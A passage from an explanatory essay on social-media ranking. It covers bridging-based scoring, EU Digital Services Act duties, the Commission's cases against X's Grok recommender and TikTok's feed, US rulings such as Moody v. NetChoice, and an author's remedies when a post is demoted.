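predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline, i_u measures how generous rater *u* is, f_u is the rater's viewpoint, and f_n is the viewpoint that note *n* appeals to. The system infers the viewpoints from patterns of agreement, so nobody has to label raters as left or right. If only one side likes a note, the product f_u × f_n accounts for most of its ratings, and i_n stays low. X shows the note only if i_n is high enough.

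The same idea could rank posts. Suppose 80 drivers and 20 residents without cars rate three posts about their town.

| Post | Drivers who approve | Other residents who approve | Share of all 100 | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry complaint about parking charges | 95% | 15% | 79% | 55% |
| Explanation of how the council spends the money | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Photograph of the bridge at sunset | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

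The complaint beats the explanation in a simple vote because drivers outnumber everyone else. Averaging the two groups, which is roughly what i_n does, puts the explanation ahead.

The usual objection to bridging is that it favours uncontroversial posts, such as the sunset photograph, which ranks first either way. An accurate report that embarrasses one side may rank no higher than the complaint, because that side won't approve of it. A platform can reduce the problem by comparing only posts on the same disputed subject, so that the explanation competes with the complaint and not with the photograph. Community Notes already has this advantage, because every note concerns a particular post that somebody has questioned.

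A harder problem is that the formula finds whichever divide best explains the ratings, which in the United States will often be the one between the parties. A post that both parties like could still insult a small minority, whose ratings would hardly affect the result.

### The regulator

A regulator can act for people whom the platform and its users are free to ignore, such as the target of a rumour that users enjoy sharing. It can also demand internal documents, and in a democracy it answers to courts and elected politicians. But a government with the power to make feeds favour "reliable" news could use it to promote news that supports the government. Regulators are also slow. X changed several of its ranking weights between August and December 2026, while the European Commission's case about X's recommender dates from December 2023.

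The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) mostly tries to avoid the danger by regulating how platforms make and explain their choices. These are the duties that bear most directly on a large platform's ranker:

| Article | What the platform must do | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Give an author reasons for restricting a post, including by demotion | Author |
| 20 | Handle complaints about such decisions | Author |
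| 27 | State the main parameters of its recommender and why some matter more than others | Any user |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year, and before launches likely to have a critical impact on them | Commission |
| 35 | Mitigate those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures | Commission |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of the feed that doesn't rely on profiling | Any user |
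| 40 | Give qualified researchers access to data for studying systemic risks | Researchers |

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to disclose only the main parameters. In *Demoted, but not labelled*, the blogger onyxdigital points out that none of the DSA's transparency rules requires a platform to publish its prompts. The rules also don't give X a special right to withhold prompts because spammers might exploit them. The only security exception the blogger found covers researchers' requests for data.

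Article 38 offers limited protection from an LLM's judgment. The alternative feed it requires must not be based on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate a person. If a model gives each post the same informativeness score for every viewer, a feed sorted by that score probably doesn't profile its readers. A platform could therefore offer it as the required alternative, and a user who switched to avoid engagement ranking would get a feed ranked entirely by the model's judgment.

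Researchers can also fail to get access in practice. NetLab UFRJ's *X/Twitter* reports that the Brazilian lab applied for access to X's data under the DSA in October 2025 and followed up several times. X rejected the request in December without further justification.

### Would "our model judged it uninformative" be enough?

Suppose a platform shows a post to fewer people and tells the author only that "our model judged it uninformative". Whether the DSA allows this depends first on why the platform demoted the post.

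Article 17 covers restrictions that a platform imposes because content is illegal or breaks its terms. If a platform restricts a post under a ban on uninformative posts, it must tell the author which rule it applied, what facts it relied on, why the post breaks the rule, whether the decision was automated and how to appeal. The five-word answer discloses the automation but omits nearly everything else. An adequate notice might say that the platform has stopped recommending the post because its terms prohibit repetitive replies, that software found the same text in ten places, and that the author can appeal within six months.

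If the platform merely prefers informative posts, as Instagram seems to, an author whose post ranks low has broken no rule. Articles 17 and 20 then probably don't apply, so the platform wouldn't owe the author an explanation. Recital 55, an explanatory passage at the start of the DSA, mentions demotion in ranking as a kind of restriction. But if every low score counted, platforms would have to notify the author of nearly every post a feed leaves out.

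The distinction between a penalty and a preference therefore matters, and the platform largely decides where it falls. Two authors on different platforms could lose the same number of readers because of the same model's output, but only the one whose platform had written the standard into its terms could demand reasons. This gives a platform that wants to avoid appeals a reason to leave the standard out of its terms.

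The other duties still apply to a preference. Under Article 27, the platform would have to mention informativeness if it were one of the most significant criteria, though users might not learn much from a single word. Under Article 34, it should examine whether the model's judgments create systemic risks, for example by disadvantaging a minority. Only tests like matched pairs could reveal that risk, because a statement that a model made a judgment gives no information about it.

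When an author does have a right to complain, Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise the decision, which can't rest solely on automated means such as a second model. Authors can also sue. In July 2024, an Amsterdam court ruled that X had broken the DSA by restricting the visibility of the Dutch researcher Danny Mekić's account without properly explaining why.

### The Commission's case against X

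On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into the Grok features that X had deployed, after people used the chatbot to make sexualised images of real people (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It separately extended its 2023 investigation of X's recommender systems. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*, the extended investigation covers all the systemic risks of those systems, including the impact of the "announced switch to a Grok-based recommender system".

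That phrase could refer to very different systems. Phoenix uses Grok's architecture to predict engagement, while Grox uses a Grok model to judge posts. A risk assessment of Phoenix would have to examine what users' reactions reward. A risk assessment of Grox would have to examine the prompts, the errors in the labels and the groups those errors affect. Assessing only one would leave out much of what X means by Grok.

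X's published assessments seem unlikely to help. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok as a possible risk. It argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, a platform could not avoid assessing an LLM ranker by treating the model as a separate product.

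The Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026) reported in January that the Commission might impose interim measures if X didn't adjust its service. In early December 2026, Vergnolle still treated the Grok investigation as undecided. The Commission doesn't appear to have reached preliminary findings on X's recommender either. When it announced its findings against TikTok in November, officials called them EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major social network's engagement-based ranking.

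After the August code release, onyxdigital still described the recommender case against X as open. Two other decisions about X could be mistaken for the end of that case. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and inadequate data access for researchers, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok AI*. In July 2026, it approved X's plan for complying with EU rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

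### The Commission's case against TikTok

The TikTok case has gone further. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* its preliminary finding that TikTok had failed to assess and mitigate the risk of "rabbit holes", in which a feed responds to someone's interest in a subject by showing them more and more of it. The Commission was concerned about videos on sadness, isolation and body image.

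The European Commission's investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. A single clip about what someone eats in a day may do no harm, but a long chain of them might. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. They also obtained internal documents, but one official said the testing didn't require access to the exact algorithm. The Commission keeps its specific test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the evidence.

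TikTok's 2025 risk report acknowledged that repeated exposure to videos that complied with its rules could still harm people. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, identifies several weaknesses in how the company assessed this risk. TikTok rated it together with social comparison, extended use and, for minors, dangerous challenges. It rated the combined risk "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them, and those ratings don't show how much of the risk came from the recommender.

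The main safeguard is "dispersion", a set of models meant to avoid recommending similar videos in a row. TikTok didn't say how much repetition it tolerates. To support the lower rating, it cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that TikTok allows, and someone could watch 50 of those about weight loss in a row without changing the removal figures. A better measure would be how often users get such runs and how long they last.

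The Commission considers TikTok's existing measures ineffective. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that pressing "not interested" may not be enough, because the algorithm gives priority to viewing time. The Commission's suggested remedies include relying more on users' explicit preferences and no longer using viewing time to choose videos.

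With those remedies, the Commission goes beyond procedure and takes a position on the ranker's values, though not on any particular video. It wants the ranker to give more weight to stated preferences and none to one engagement signal. Milli and colleagues' results for political tweets give that position some support, but their simulation suggests that the remedy could also reduce how much people see from political opponents.

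TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted how its platform works. It also said it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see. TikTok can now inspect the case file and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Depending on the final wording, a platform might comply by adding an LLM's quality score. The law could then shift influence from children's clicks to a model whose criteria are harder to inspect.

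### Moody v. NetChoice and the AI question

In the United States, the platform's claim to be an editor has constitutional backing. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Texas law barred them from discriminating by viewpoint. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, argued that the laws violated the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction.

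The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan also wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it applies its own standards to decide which posts a feed includes and how to order them. She added that a state may not interfere with those choices just to get a better balance of views. Three justices who agreed only with sending the cases back called this part of the opinion non-binding.

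The majority left open how to treat a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and applies no content standards of the platform's own. X's ranker is hard to classify because Phoenix predicts behaviour, but people at X chose to count a reply ten times as much as a like. X could call that weighting an editorial choice, while a state could reply that it doesn't express a view about any post.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority and wrote separately about AI. In her view, if people decide to remove posts that take a certain position and write an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects their decision even if the software does most of the deleting. She left open what follows if the owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and simply tell it to remove "hateful" content. A language model might then decide what is hateful, and she questioned whether any human would have made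 an expressive choice to exclude a particular post.

The same question applies to "informative". A company that tells its model to favour posts with facts that a reader could check has chosen a standard, which the model applies much as a junior editor would, whereas a company whose whole prompt is "Rank these posts" has chosen almost no standard. If courts take Barrett's question seriously, a company should have a stronger claim to protection the more precisely it specifies its ranker's values. That would give companies a legal reason to write detailed specifications, though not necessarily to publish them.

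Federal appeals courts have since disagreed about whether Section 230, the law that protects platforms from liability for what others post, also covers how platforms rank those posts. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after attempting a "blackout challenge" when TikTok had recommended a video of it. The court reasoned from *Moody* that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 didn't block the family's claim. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another appeals court held that Section 230 does protect a platform when its algorithm arranges other people's posts. Depending on the court, a company that calls its ranking speech may therefore gain protection from regulation but lose some protection from lawsuits.

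In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), a third appeals court refused to block the main part of a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors. The court reasoned that whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works, and that NetChoice had not shown how all the feeds covered by the law work. That year, the trial judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* declined, at an early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. *Garcia* involved conversations, not ranking, so it is only a hint about how courts might treat a model's labels.

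Duties to explain are also less secure in the United States. The Florida and Texas laws required platforms to give reasons when they removed posts, and in *Moody* the Supreme Court told the lower courts to consider whether this requirement unduly burdened the platforms' expression. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. An American version of Article 17 or 27 would probably face similar challenges.

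### Tools for authors and readers

X's "Under the Hood" pilot lets eligible users download a file about the labels that X attached to their account and posts in the previous month. No American law requires X to give them this information. X said it wanted people to be able to check whether a platform was limiting their reach, Social Media Today reported in August 2026.

To be eligible, an account must be at least a year old and have published ten or more posts in the previous month, according to a screen reproduced by Roboin Blog (2026). These conditions exclude newcomers, who depend most on recommendations. X also started with a random group of eligible accounts.

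The screen describes its contents as "aggregate stats", so an author who learns that two of 40 posts had a spam label may still have to guess which two. According to Washenko's *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (2026), X added notices in September about posts and accounts whose visibility it had reduced to comply with local laws. The tool also names the country that asked for the restriction, according to Begeek's *Le shadowban devient un peu moins mystérieux sur X* (2026). Authors can then complain to that country's government instead of to X.

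The tool reports labels, but a ranker can demote a post without one. In X's code, the blogger onyxdigital found that a reply can get a ranking score of 0 even when its author is exempt from the accompanying label, as government accounts are. A ministry whose reply was ranked at the bottom of a conversation might therefore find nothing about it in its file. The blogger had not seen an actual file and could not tell how often this happens. Where X stores the model's reason for a score, it keeps only the last 500 characters, so even an author who obtained the reason might not see its beginning.

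Under the Hood lets an author challenge a label that X admits to having applied. Readers' controls affect only what appears on the reader's own screen, so muting a word or pressing "not interested" can't restore an author's reach. The TikTok case also shows that a "not interested" button may do little if the ranker prioritizes viewing time.

Third-party feeds, such as those on Bluesky, let people avoid the platform's ranking formula entirely, and some take written requests. But a post's author has no more right to appear in these feeds than in the platform's own, and a volunteer who runs one may have no appeals process.

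### One demoted post

Suppose a woman in Ghent posts the parking complaint on X. Her 300 followers see it and some reply, but it reaches almost nobody else. Several of X's labels would cause this. According to Antipov, posts with certain spam labels stay visible to an author's followers, but X stops recommending them to strangers. The same thing would happen if strangers had no interest in parking in Ghent, and she can't tell from her profile which was the cause.

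If X has included her in the pilot, she can download her file the following month. A spam label in the file would give her something to dispute. If Grok had instead given the complaint a low quality score that affected the ranking, the file might show no sign of this.

If X restricted her for breaking its rules, it should have told her under the DSA. If it hasn't, she can complain to X, which must involve a member of staff in the decision. She can then take the dispute to an independent settlement body, whose decisions don't bind X, or go to court as Mekić did. If the low reach came from an ordinary ranking preference, she probably can't use any of these routes.

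Even a successful appeal would probably come too late for this post, because X's ranker discards posts after 48 hours. Winning would help her more if the label was on her account, because a label left there could limit her next posts too.

She can also complain to Belgium's digital services regulator, which can pass the matter to its counterpart in Ireland, where X has its EU headquarters. If many people report similar losses, the Commission might treat them as evidence of a systemic risk. It could then order X to change its system, but it wouldn't rule on where her post belonged in anyone's feed. If X gave them access, researchers could test whether Grok marks down posts like hers, but they would probably publish their results long after the council had voted on the charges.

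Her followers have a quicker remedy, since they can switch to the time-ordered feed and see the post regardless of how Grok rates it. But the people she most wants to reach don't follow her yet, and they can't ask for a post they don't know about.

If she lived in Ohio, she could still use the pilot and her readers could switch feeds, but she would have no general right to be given reasons or to appeal. If she sued to have the post restored, X could cite *Moody* and argue that it had made an editorial choice. Her lawyer could then raise Barrett's question of who at X had made that choice.
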